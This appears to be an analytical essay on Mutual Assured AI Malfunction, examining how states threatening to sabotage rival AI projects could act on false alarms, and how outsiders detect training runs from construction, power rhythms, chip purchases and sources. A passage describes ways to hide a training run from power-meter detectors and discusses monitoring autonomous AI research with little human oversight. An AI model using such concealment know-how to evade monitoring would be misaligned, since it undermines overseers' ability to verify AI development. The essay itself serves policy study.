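# Mistaken Intelligence and False Alarms When States Threaten to Sabotage Rival AI Projects

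## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project and the ways it can go wrong

A sabotage threat is one state's warning that it will disable another's AI project before the project produces something dangerous. The means range from covert tampering with software to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centers. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal to deter bids for AI dominance through such threats. A state that makes the threat has to judge from outside, usually on incomplete intelligence, whether a project is dangerous, and it can be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a simple case in *Against racing to AGI*. A state wrongly believes that its opponent is training its most advanced system in a certain data center, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide such work. To keep its threat believable, the state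 considers firing missiles at the data center, which could start a nuclear war.

### The parts of an AI project

A frontier AI project, meaning one at or near the leading edge of what AI can do, needs chips before anything else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. These chips are housed in a data center, a warehouse or campus of warehouses with its own cooling equipment and a large supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site operating in November 2026 as one that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. It has about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data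 centers*, a collection of research based on satellite images and permits, describes the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Researchers then decide how to use the chips. In a training run, the model processes a vast amount of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. Further training fits the model to particular uses. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, though there are economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months. Training produces a file of weights, which its owner can copy to other sites.

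The final training run that produces a named model is a small part of the work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are roughly 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. The same data centers may also serve finished models to customers, as Epoch AI points out, so a busy data center may not be hosting a frontier training run.

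A saboteur could target almost any part of an AI project, including its power supply, cooling, chips, code and staff. The finished model is the worst target, because copies elsewhere can survive the loss of any one building. Sabotage therefore has to come early, when outsiders know least about what the project will produce.

The usual explanation for why a state would want to sabotage a rival's AI project is fear that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the term for a state's ability to get its way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from a rival's retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear. But a government might act on the fear anyway, even if the project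 belonged to a private company. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. These writers treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, likewise argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting lead for the winner drives an all-out race.

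It is much less clear how likely such fear is to lead to an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that states have gone to war because they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage, but they also give reasons to doubt that an attack would follow. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not work. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues, drawing on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless activity. Still, they think either power might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other's AI were visibly improving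 itself very rapidly.

### Retaliation, prevention and preemption

Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the threat to destroy an attacker in retaliation. A state whose missile submarines can survive a first strike can wait until the warheads have landed before it responds. False warnings were a danger in the Cold War too, mostly where a government planned to launch before the incoming missiles arrived rather than wait.

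A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the AI it fears exists, so it must use intelligence to judge the rival's progress instead of responding to an event. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) contrasts MAIM with the nuclear standoff on this point. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) worry that a balance of sabotage threats would stay stable only while states could both see into one another's projects and disrupt them. Security at the leading projects would have to be good enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but poor enough for foreign governments to watch and interfere. It's not obvious that anyone can deliberately keep security at that level.

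Preventive and preemptive strikes are different, though people often use the two words as synonyms. A preemptive strike responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent or under way. A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may form later, at a time the striking state chooses. Preemption is widely accepted as self-defense, while prevention has far fewer defenders.

Sabotage of a training run is nearly always preventive, because a half-trained model isn't being used to attack anyone and its owners may have no plan to use it that way. A run due to finish in two weeks can seem as urgent as an army massing at the border, but finishing it would only give the rival a capability, and whether an attack would follow is a guess. Sabotage therefore requires more from intelligence than preemption does, since a government that preempts can point to fueled missiles or troop movements.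 Before sabotaging an AI project, a government has to be right about what the project is, how capable the resulting model will be, and what the rival would do with it.

### Three kinds of mistake

One kind of mistake is to misjudge what a facility is doing or how far its work has progressed. For example, a government might see a rival's new data center draw full power for two months, wrongly conclude that it is running a decisive training run rather than answering chatbot queries, and wreck it. Such mistakes seem easy to make because AI, unlike planes and missiles, "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and even the people who test AI systems often misjudge their capabilities.

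A state can also mistake an accident for sabotage. Suppose a faulty software update ruins a model seven weeks into training, and the owner's security service, which has spent months expecting foreign interference, reports an attack. A sabotage threat alone makes this mistake more likely. Covert interference works best when it resembles an ordinary malfunction, so a state that has threatened it gives its rival a reason to suspect every malfunction. The reverse error, missing real sabotage, is possible too. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could lead a state into a confrontation without knowing that its own systems were already compromised.

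The remaining kind of error is blaming the wrong actor. For example, a criminal gang might break into an AI laboratory through rented servers, and the laboratory's government might retaliate against a foreign power it already distrusted.

A state that misjudges a rival's facility may launch an unwarranted attack, while one that mistakes an accident in its own data center for sabotage, or blames the wrong country for a real break-in, may retaliate against an innocent country. Better spying on foreign projects would help prevent the first mistake but do little for a government that cannot tell why its own training run failed.

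A state can misjudge a rival's facilities in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is concluding that a threatening project exists when it does not. A false negative is failing to notice one that does. In AI Frontiers' examples, American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a surge toward superintelligence when the chips were for a national cloud computing service, or they might miss China's adoption of a powerful new model design that needs no unusual stockpile.

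With the same evidence, a government that tries to miss fewer dangerous projects will tend to raise more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose it uses a crude rule that treats any AI data center above 900 megawatts as suspect. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, two of the tracked sites exceed that threshold, but OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is below it at about 824 megawatts. If Abilene held the dangerous project, the government would miss it. Lowering the threshold to 100 megawatts would catch Abilene, along with many sites that do nothing alarming. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which gives Abilene a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts, so it could be above the 900-megawatt threshold after all. Only better evidence, such as knowledge of what the chips are running, can reduce both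 kinds of error together.

How much evidence a government requires before it acts depends on whether it fears missing a real threat more than acting on a false alarm. AI Frontiers expects fear to lower the threshold, since a state that misses a real bid for superintelligence could lose its independence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to be disbelieving, which would raise it. Both effects seem plausible, perhaps for the same government in different years. The share of alarms that prove false also depends on how rare real threats are.

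### Likelihood and confidence

Leaders deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project would probably work from an intelligence estimate, a reasoned judgment on a question that the evidence does not settle. The most authoritative American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which states the joint view of the intelligence agencies. The CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how an early Cold War NIE on a possible attack on Yugoslavia was written. The agencies sent in written contributions, a central office produced a draft, about twenty specialists labored over it, and a committee under the Director of Central Intelligence revised and approved it. After the drafters decided how likely the attack was, they still had to find words that would convey exactly that judgment.

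US intelligence agencies now have a fixed vocabulary for expressing probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99. So when analysts call it likely that a rival is training a dangerous model, they are allowing a 20 to 45 percent chance that it is not.

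Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true. Confidence is a rating of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Anyone who has examined an ordinary coin can say with high confidence that the likelihood of heads is 50 percent. An analyst who thinks something is very likely, but only on the word of one source whom nobody has been able to check, should report low confidence. Research at the US intelligence agencies' National Intelligence University found that criteria for confidence levels are based mainly on the quality of the sources, and that some also include the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. It also found that senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids.

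The difference between likelihood and confidence matters when a state is deciding whether to sabotage. Suppose two estimates each give a 70 percent chance that a certain data center houses a threatening project. One is based on several independent sources inside the project, the other on a single defector and some satellite pictures. Another month of spying might move the weaker estimate to 20 percent or to 95, so the state has a lot to gain by waiting. It would probably change the stronger estimate little. A leader who hears "high confidence" as "almost certain" misses this distinction and may overlook the 30 percent chance of hitting the wrong target.

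### Why weapons programs are the nearest precedents

Governments have very little history of acting on estimates like these about AI, but they have much more with suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, which pose fairly similar problems. Outsiders had to infer a capability from dual-use facilities, which have both civilian and military purposes. A plant that makes medicines might also make ingredients for nerve gas, and equipment that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Secrecy proved little, since states also hide innocent military and industrial work, much as AI companies guard their methods from competitors. Waiting for better evidence could also mean losing the chance to act. Once a reactor is running, bombing it may spread radioactive material, and once a model is finished, its owner can copy it to places a saboteur can't reach.

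The comparison between AI projects and weapons programs is imperfect. A nuclear program needs special materials that leave physical traces, whereas a data center can switch from serving customers to training a model with no change to the building. An AI project may also belong to a company whose government only partly knows what the company is doing, which makes intentions harder to read. And unlike the United States and China, the states whose suspected weapons sites were attacked in the best-known cases (Iraq, Sudan, Syria and Iran) had no nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate against a mistaken attack.

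## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the dispute over false alarms

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in March 2025, in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The proposal's name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Critics have raised many objections, and a good number of them are based on the worry that states would attack projects that posed no threat.

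### Why the authors expect sabotage

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction think a state will fear a rival's superintelligence project whether the project goes well or badly. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may be able to develop new weapons far faster than anyone else and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

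They also think sabotage is feasible. Frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow an AI project down.

The possible responses form an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. It runs from espionage through covert interference, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on facilities to wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure was enough before trying a harsher one.

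The authors most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. The term doesn't cover human researchers using AI tools. They worry that research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, with very little human oversight. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects a recursion to take months, and he thinks outsiders could detect and disrupt it.

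According to the paper, a state can expect others to disable its AI project if any rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. That belief can trigger sabotage even if the project is not dangerous and its owner has done nothing hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja write that projects face disruption "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". Despite the word "imminent", most such sabotage would be preventive.

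Because any one rival could sabotage a project, the most fearful rival sets the threshold for an attack. Suppose three rivals each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is intolerable. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would make the mistake would be about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). In reality they would share some evidence, so the figure would probably be lower, but it would still be higher than for a single rival. Rivals also differ in their reasons for restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models.

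"Superintelligence Strategy" addresses the risk of attacks on the wrong target. It recommends that states learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that nobody wrecks a data center that only runs consumer services. It also suggests building data centers in remote places, which would make a mistaken attack less deadly but no less likely. Its other recommendations include talks about red lines, leaving AI projects open to sabotage instead of fortifying them, and, eventually, inspections.

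As Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, it isn't entirely clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both, since the paper proposing it argues that states will threaten sabotage anyway and should therefore do it in an orderly way. If the sabotage is coming regardless, MAIM only has to make it less chaotic. If governments have a real choice, MAIM's supporters also have to answer for any mistaken attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

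### Arnold's four problems and the pressure to strike first

The examples of a misread chip stockpile and an overlooked model design come from an AI Frontiers essay by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold. He finds several problems with relying on states to observe one another's progress. Chips, computing capacity and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap R1 model showed in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies or inspectors to follow. The work is also spread widely, with at least a dozen companies developing frontier models in the United States alone, some of them at several sites.

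The remaining problem Arnold raises is that spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who copies files to learn how far a project has gotten may also be stealing what a rival needs to catch up, and the victim can't easily tell which the agent intended. A state might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. If a rival caught it doing so, the rival would presumably be less likely to believe its honest denials too, including a true explanation of why it was buying so many chips.

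Arnold argues that these problems can create a spiral toward striking first. An American official might reason that China will attack if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence, so the United States should attack first. A Chinese official can reason the same way, and each knows that the other can. This can begin even if neither country has a dangerous project, as long as each suspects that its rival wrongly thinks it has one.

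I'm not sure the spiral would be as strong as in the nuclear case.

A nuclear first strike is tempting when it can destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate. Wrecking a data center leaves the victim's missiles and cyber units intact, so the victim can still retaliate against the attacker's data centers. A defender of MAIM made much the same point in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay. But a first strike could look like the last chance if a rival seems about to get AI good enough to block any later attack, as in Arnold's scenario of a very fast breakthrough.

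Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of Arnold's premises. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict and could plausibly drive states into early or miscalculated escalation. But they blame these risks on the race to superintelligence, which they argue would produce the same fears even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, MAIM would reduce the danger by replacing unstructured preemption with known steps, regular talks and verification. This answer works only if announcing the threat does not itself produce more alarms.

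### Recognizing the critical moment

In the same month as the proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that no one would know when to act, because the critical moment in a rival's AI development would be so hard to identify. They argued that each side would therefore scrutinize the other with an intensity close to paranoia, which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

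Mazarr, one of the three, has since written in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. If so, the hair trigger seems less likely, because governments would rarely face a decision that could not wait another month. But a government that expects a sudden leap will still feel pressure to act quickly, and Mazarr grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality.

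Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would stop anyone. A state loses about as much by giving up its project as by carrying on until a rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even then, because it could steer the state away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend money on protection. That may be true, but many projects would then run close to the point at which the rival would sabotage them, where they are hardest to judge.

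Abecassis argues that a red line deters only if a state can't do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and both know where it is. A recursion makes a poor red line on all three counts. A model that is good at programming is probably also good at AI research, so a company can approach the line without trying to. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and better tools can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government faces the same uncertainties with much less information.

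A state can also move toward the forbidden activity in steps too small to justify a response, which Abecassis calls salami slicing. Suppose AI systems do 80 percent of a company's research this year and 90 percent next year. A rival may be too late to stop the company if it waits for 100 percent, but if it acts at 90 percent, it may attack a company that always intended to keep people in charge.

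Abecassis adds that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the dispute, also expects the early stages of an American recursion to be slow enough for China to notice.

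A state can respond only in the time left after its intelligence agency notices a rival's recursion. If the recursion takes six months and the agency detects it after four, officials have two months to check the evidence, deliver a warning and try the milder steps. That is better than the minutes a missile warning allows, but officials who don't know whether they have two months or two years may well assume two months.

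If a recursion turns out to be too late a line, Hendrycks and Khoja say, states could use inspections and other transparency measures to enforce an earlier one. Abecassis also favors earlier lines, perhaps at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Such lines are easier to monitor, so a state would make fewer mistakes about whether a rival had crossed them. They are also further from the danger, so more of the projects that crossed them would be harmless. A state enforcing a limit on chips could identify every violation correctly and still destroy a data center used for medical research.

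MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to help win the necessary transparency, since states can use it to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs transparency to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to get it by threatening to punish the crossing. A state could instead threaten a rival's other assets until the rival let inspectors in. Abecassis regards this as unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. It would also endanger any state that refused inspection for innocent reasons, such as protecting commercial secrets.

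### Vague threats and small first steps

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, it is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew that no one would fire.

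These examples are reasonable evidence that vague threats can deter. They are less reassuring about false alarms, because in both the threatening state can see what happened. A blackout is obvious and radar can follow a jet, so the uncertainty is about how that state will respond. With an AI project, the threatening state may also be unsure whether its rival has done what it warned against. If its red line is vague, its analysts have no agreed standard for deciding, and the most anxious agency or minister may end up setting one.

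Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states clarify their red lines through continuing talks. If talks fail, they say, a rival would learn from the early steps on the escalation ladder that it had crossed a line. Delaney likewise expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

If the alarm is false, starting with minor sabotage limits the damage and gives the target a chance to prove its innocence. But the target may not understand the warning. It won't know it has been warned if it mistakes covert interference for a malfunction. If it does recognize an attack, it still has to work out which activity the attacker objected to. A company that was only serving chatbot users wouldn't know what to stop, and its government might conclude that the attacker simply wanted to get ahead.

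### Whether states would act at all

A false alarm does most of its harm when someone acts on it, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would act. They list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, a clear view of incoming attacks, and forces able to retaliate after a first strike. They say Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks four of these conditions and may lack the other three.

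They also see political obstacles. Governments regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. A government would attack only if it was very confident that its rival was about to dominate it and was willing to risk a nuclear response. The US government's 2018 nuclear policy review left open the possibility of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. And if China did threaten sabotage, the United States might think it was bluffing.

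Hendrycks and Khoja think this underestimates security agencies, whose job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. They also argue that norms can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They consider the nuclear checklist the wrong test because MAIM relies on disabling a project in advance rather than on retaliation.

Wartime attacks on data centers have weakened one part of the objection. In October 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukrainian drones took out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own. But retaliation between countries already at war is weak evidence that the United States or China would start a conflict over a training run.

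Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects. Development continued on both sides, but more slowly. Players don't live with the consequences, so they may be more willing to attack than real officials would be.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the question, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

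- about 70 percent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence
- about 60 percent that China, if it expects this, will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months
- about 60 percent that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. The third, American acquiescence, is irrelevant to the risk of a mistaken attack. The first two alone imply a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese sabotage, and the calculation does not assume that China's fears are correct.

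These doubts give less reason to fear that states would attack too hastily. If governments are as reluctant as Wildeford and Delaney suppose, they will ignore many false alarms, along with some true ones. But the reluctance may not last through a crisis. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. Officials at war would also have little time to check what a data center was doing.

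### Whether announcing the threat adds false alarms

Hendrycks and Khoja are at least partly right that the danger comes from the race. Even without MAIM, intelligence agencies would watch foreign AI projects and misread some of them. A government with secret plans for sabotage could act on a bad estimate just as easily as one that had announced its plans, and its rival would not know what to avoid. A clear announcement might prevent some mistakes. If Washington has told Beijing that it objects to fully autonomous AI research, then a large purchase of chips is not in itself a violation, and Beijing has a reason to explain what the chips are for.

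But an announcement also gives the rival a reason to hide or disperse its data centers, since it now knows they may be targets. Among MAIM's critics, Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would fortify its projects and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to judge where to strike, and Mazarr's alternative to MAIM includes concealing and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure. In the scenario from *Against racing to AGI*, hidden work could lead to a strike on the wrong data center. A race would bring secrecy too, since companies want to stop rivals from stealing their models. But preventing theft mostly means protecting files and staff, while the threat of sabotage gives a state reason to conceal where the work is done.

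Fortification causes a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival fortifies its project and refuses transparency and negotiation despite intermediate escalation, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a state with a harmless project would also want to protect it after a few cyberattacks. Suppose that without any threat, 60 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones would be heavily fortified, a ratio of six. Under a sabotage threat, the figures might be 90 and 60 percent, a ratio of only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but it seems likely that a threat would lower the ratio. An analyst who kept relying on the old ratio would then raise many more false alarms.

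Announcing a threat also makes it harder to hold back. Suppose a government has said it will sabotage any recursion, and its analysts then report one with low confidence. If it does nothing, rivals may decide that the threat was empty. A government that had never made the threat could wait for better evidence without damaging its reputation.

The ladder offsets some of this by making the first response to a false alarm mild, but only if its lower steps, such as cyberattacks, remain usable. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack, partly because AI systems may find and fix their own security flaws. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes, and a false alarm could be far more dangerous.

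So the reply that these dangers come from the race seems to work for MAIM with all its safeguards, but not for the threat alone. The paper's supporters and critics have not settled how the two compare with a race without such a threat. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that both carry a risk of nuclear escalation and that it can't determine which risk is greater.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Barnett and Scher are hopeful that states could deliberately learn more about one another's projects. But the threat would probably come before any inspections, because a government can announce a threat by itself in an afternoon and needs its rival's consent to inspect. For some time, the threat would then encourage states to conceal their projects, without inspections to counter the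 concealment.

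## What outsiders can learn about a rival's training run

Without inspections, an intelligence agency has to judge a foreign AI project by traces such as construction, purchases, staff movements, publications and conversations. Some of these are good evidence of how much computing power a rival has, but much weaker evidence of what the rival is doing with it, which is what a government considering sabotage most needs to know.

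### Construction, power and cooling

A large AI data center is hard to hide from satellites because it produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually has to stand on the roof or around the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts look for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. The analysts count the cooling units and their fans to estimate the site's power, then infer the type of chip from estimates of what the owner has bought.

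Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when crews began clearing land. Analysts inferred that the first building was running by June 2025, partly from the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers but no water vapor above them, and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were turning and there were cars out front. In August the site had an estimated capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI puts that at about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

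Construction therefore gives outsiders early warning, in this case about 20 months before the first building was running. But they can infer little about its purpose, since a national cloud service would need the same buildings.

The estimates can also be wrong. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, though nobody outside them knows by how much.

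Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. An automated classifier they cite found every data center above that size in its test and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container. A frontier training run needs far more chips than that, but a state could spread experiments over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders can't rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state deliberately hides its work.

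Electricity records are of limited help because data centers are not the only sites that draw a large, steady load day and night. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and some use up to 500 megawatts. A foreign agency would also have to steal the records or persuade a utility to share them. A determined state might avoid the grid altogether by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

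### Training or serving customers

None of this shows whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. The building looks the same either way, and spinning fans show only that the chips are producing heat.

Outsiders may not even know whose work a data center is running. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the power of a Google site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts, but lists Google DeepMind as its user only speculatively. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, another large site, but Epoch AI lists its user as Anthropic, a competitor.

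Training produces a recognizable pattern in a datacentre's power use. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve customers don't share this rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for the rhythm and tested it on simulated data. From five minutes of readings, it caught at least 96 percent of the training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

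There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so at that rate an innocent site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's readings and set the detector to allow roughly one false alarm per thousand innocent days. Of the methods they tried for hiding a run, the most effective was varying the amount of work in each step, but the detector still flagged 87 percent of those runs within a day. In a small test on real hardware, this method nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well.

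These results depend on a meter attached to the site's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. A satellite can't do that, so a foreign government would need the owner's consent or an agent on the premises. Even with a meter, the detector only finds a rhythm in the site's power use. Processing a large batch of requests can produce a similar rhythm, as can some computing unrelated to AI. Batteries installed to protect the grid could also hide the rhythm, even where the owner isn't trying to conceal anything. If a training run is confirmed, the model being trained might still be one that forecasts the weather.

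A recursion would be even harder to recognize, because much of it would not be training. The thousands of AI systems doing research would be finished models, and from outside they would look much like models answering customers. The experiments they ran could be fairly small. An agency that watched only for enormous training runs could miss a recursion and raise the alarm over an ordinary new product.

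### Purchases, people and words

Chip purchases are one of the earliest signs of a training run, since Epoch AI assumes a gap of about three months between a chip's sale and its use. A complete count of a rival's purchases would also put an upper limit on what it can do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for several frontier training runs.

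Chip smuggling is weaker evidence of a secret military project than it seems. American export controls bar China from buying the best chips, so a Chinese company that wants them for a chatbot has the same reason to use shell companies as one that wants them for a military project. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are.

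Staff movements can reveal a new project before it produces anything. If a dozen specialists in automated research join one company and stop publishing, the company may be starting secret work, or it may have offered better pay and banned publication to protect its products.

Publications reveal more about methods and people, but they describe work already done. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, looked at who wrote the five papers that DeepSeek had made public since its founding in 2023. More than half the authors had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions. The study was useful evidence that China could train its own experts, but it appeared after DeepSeek had surprised outside observers.

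A released model is the best evidence of what a laboratory can do, because outsiders can test it. But outsiders get this evidence last, usually too late for sabotage, and the laboratory may have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

Intercepted communications and human sources are the only signs that bear directly on intentions, and they can arrive before any construction begins, but it is hard to know how seriously to take them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, talks in detail about the company's computing resources and Huawei's AI hardware. Even with the transcript, analysts still had to work out how good Huawei's systems were in practice and what DeepSeek could realistically do with its chips.

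Ambitious talk is especially hard to interpret. AI Frontiers points out that all the major American laboratories have said publicly that they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, or superintelligence. If Chinese intelligence recorded an American executive promising staff that superintelligence was close, it would learn little beyond what the company had already said in public.

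### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. The company said its models matched or beat the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

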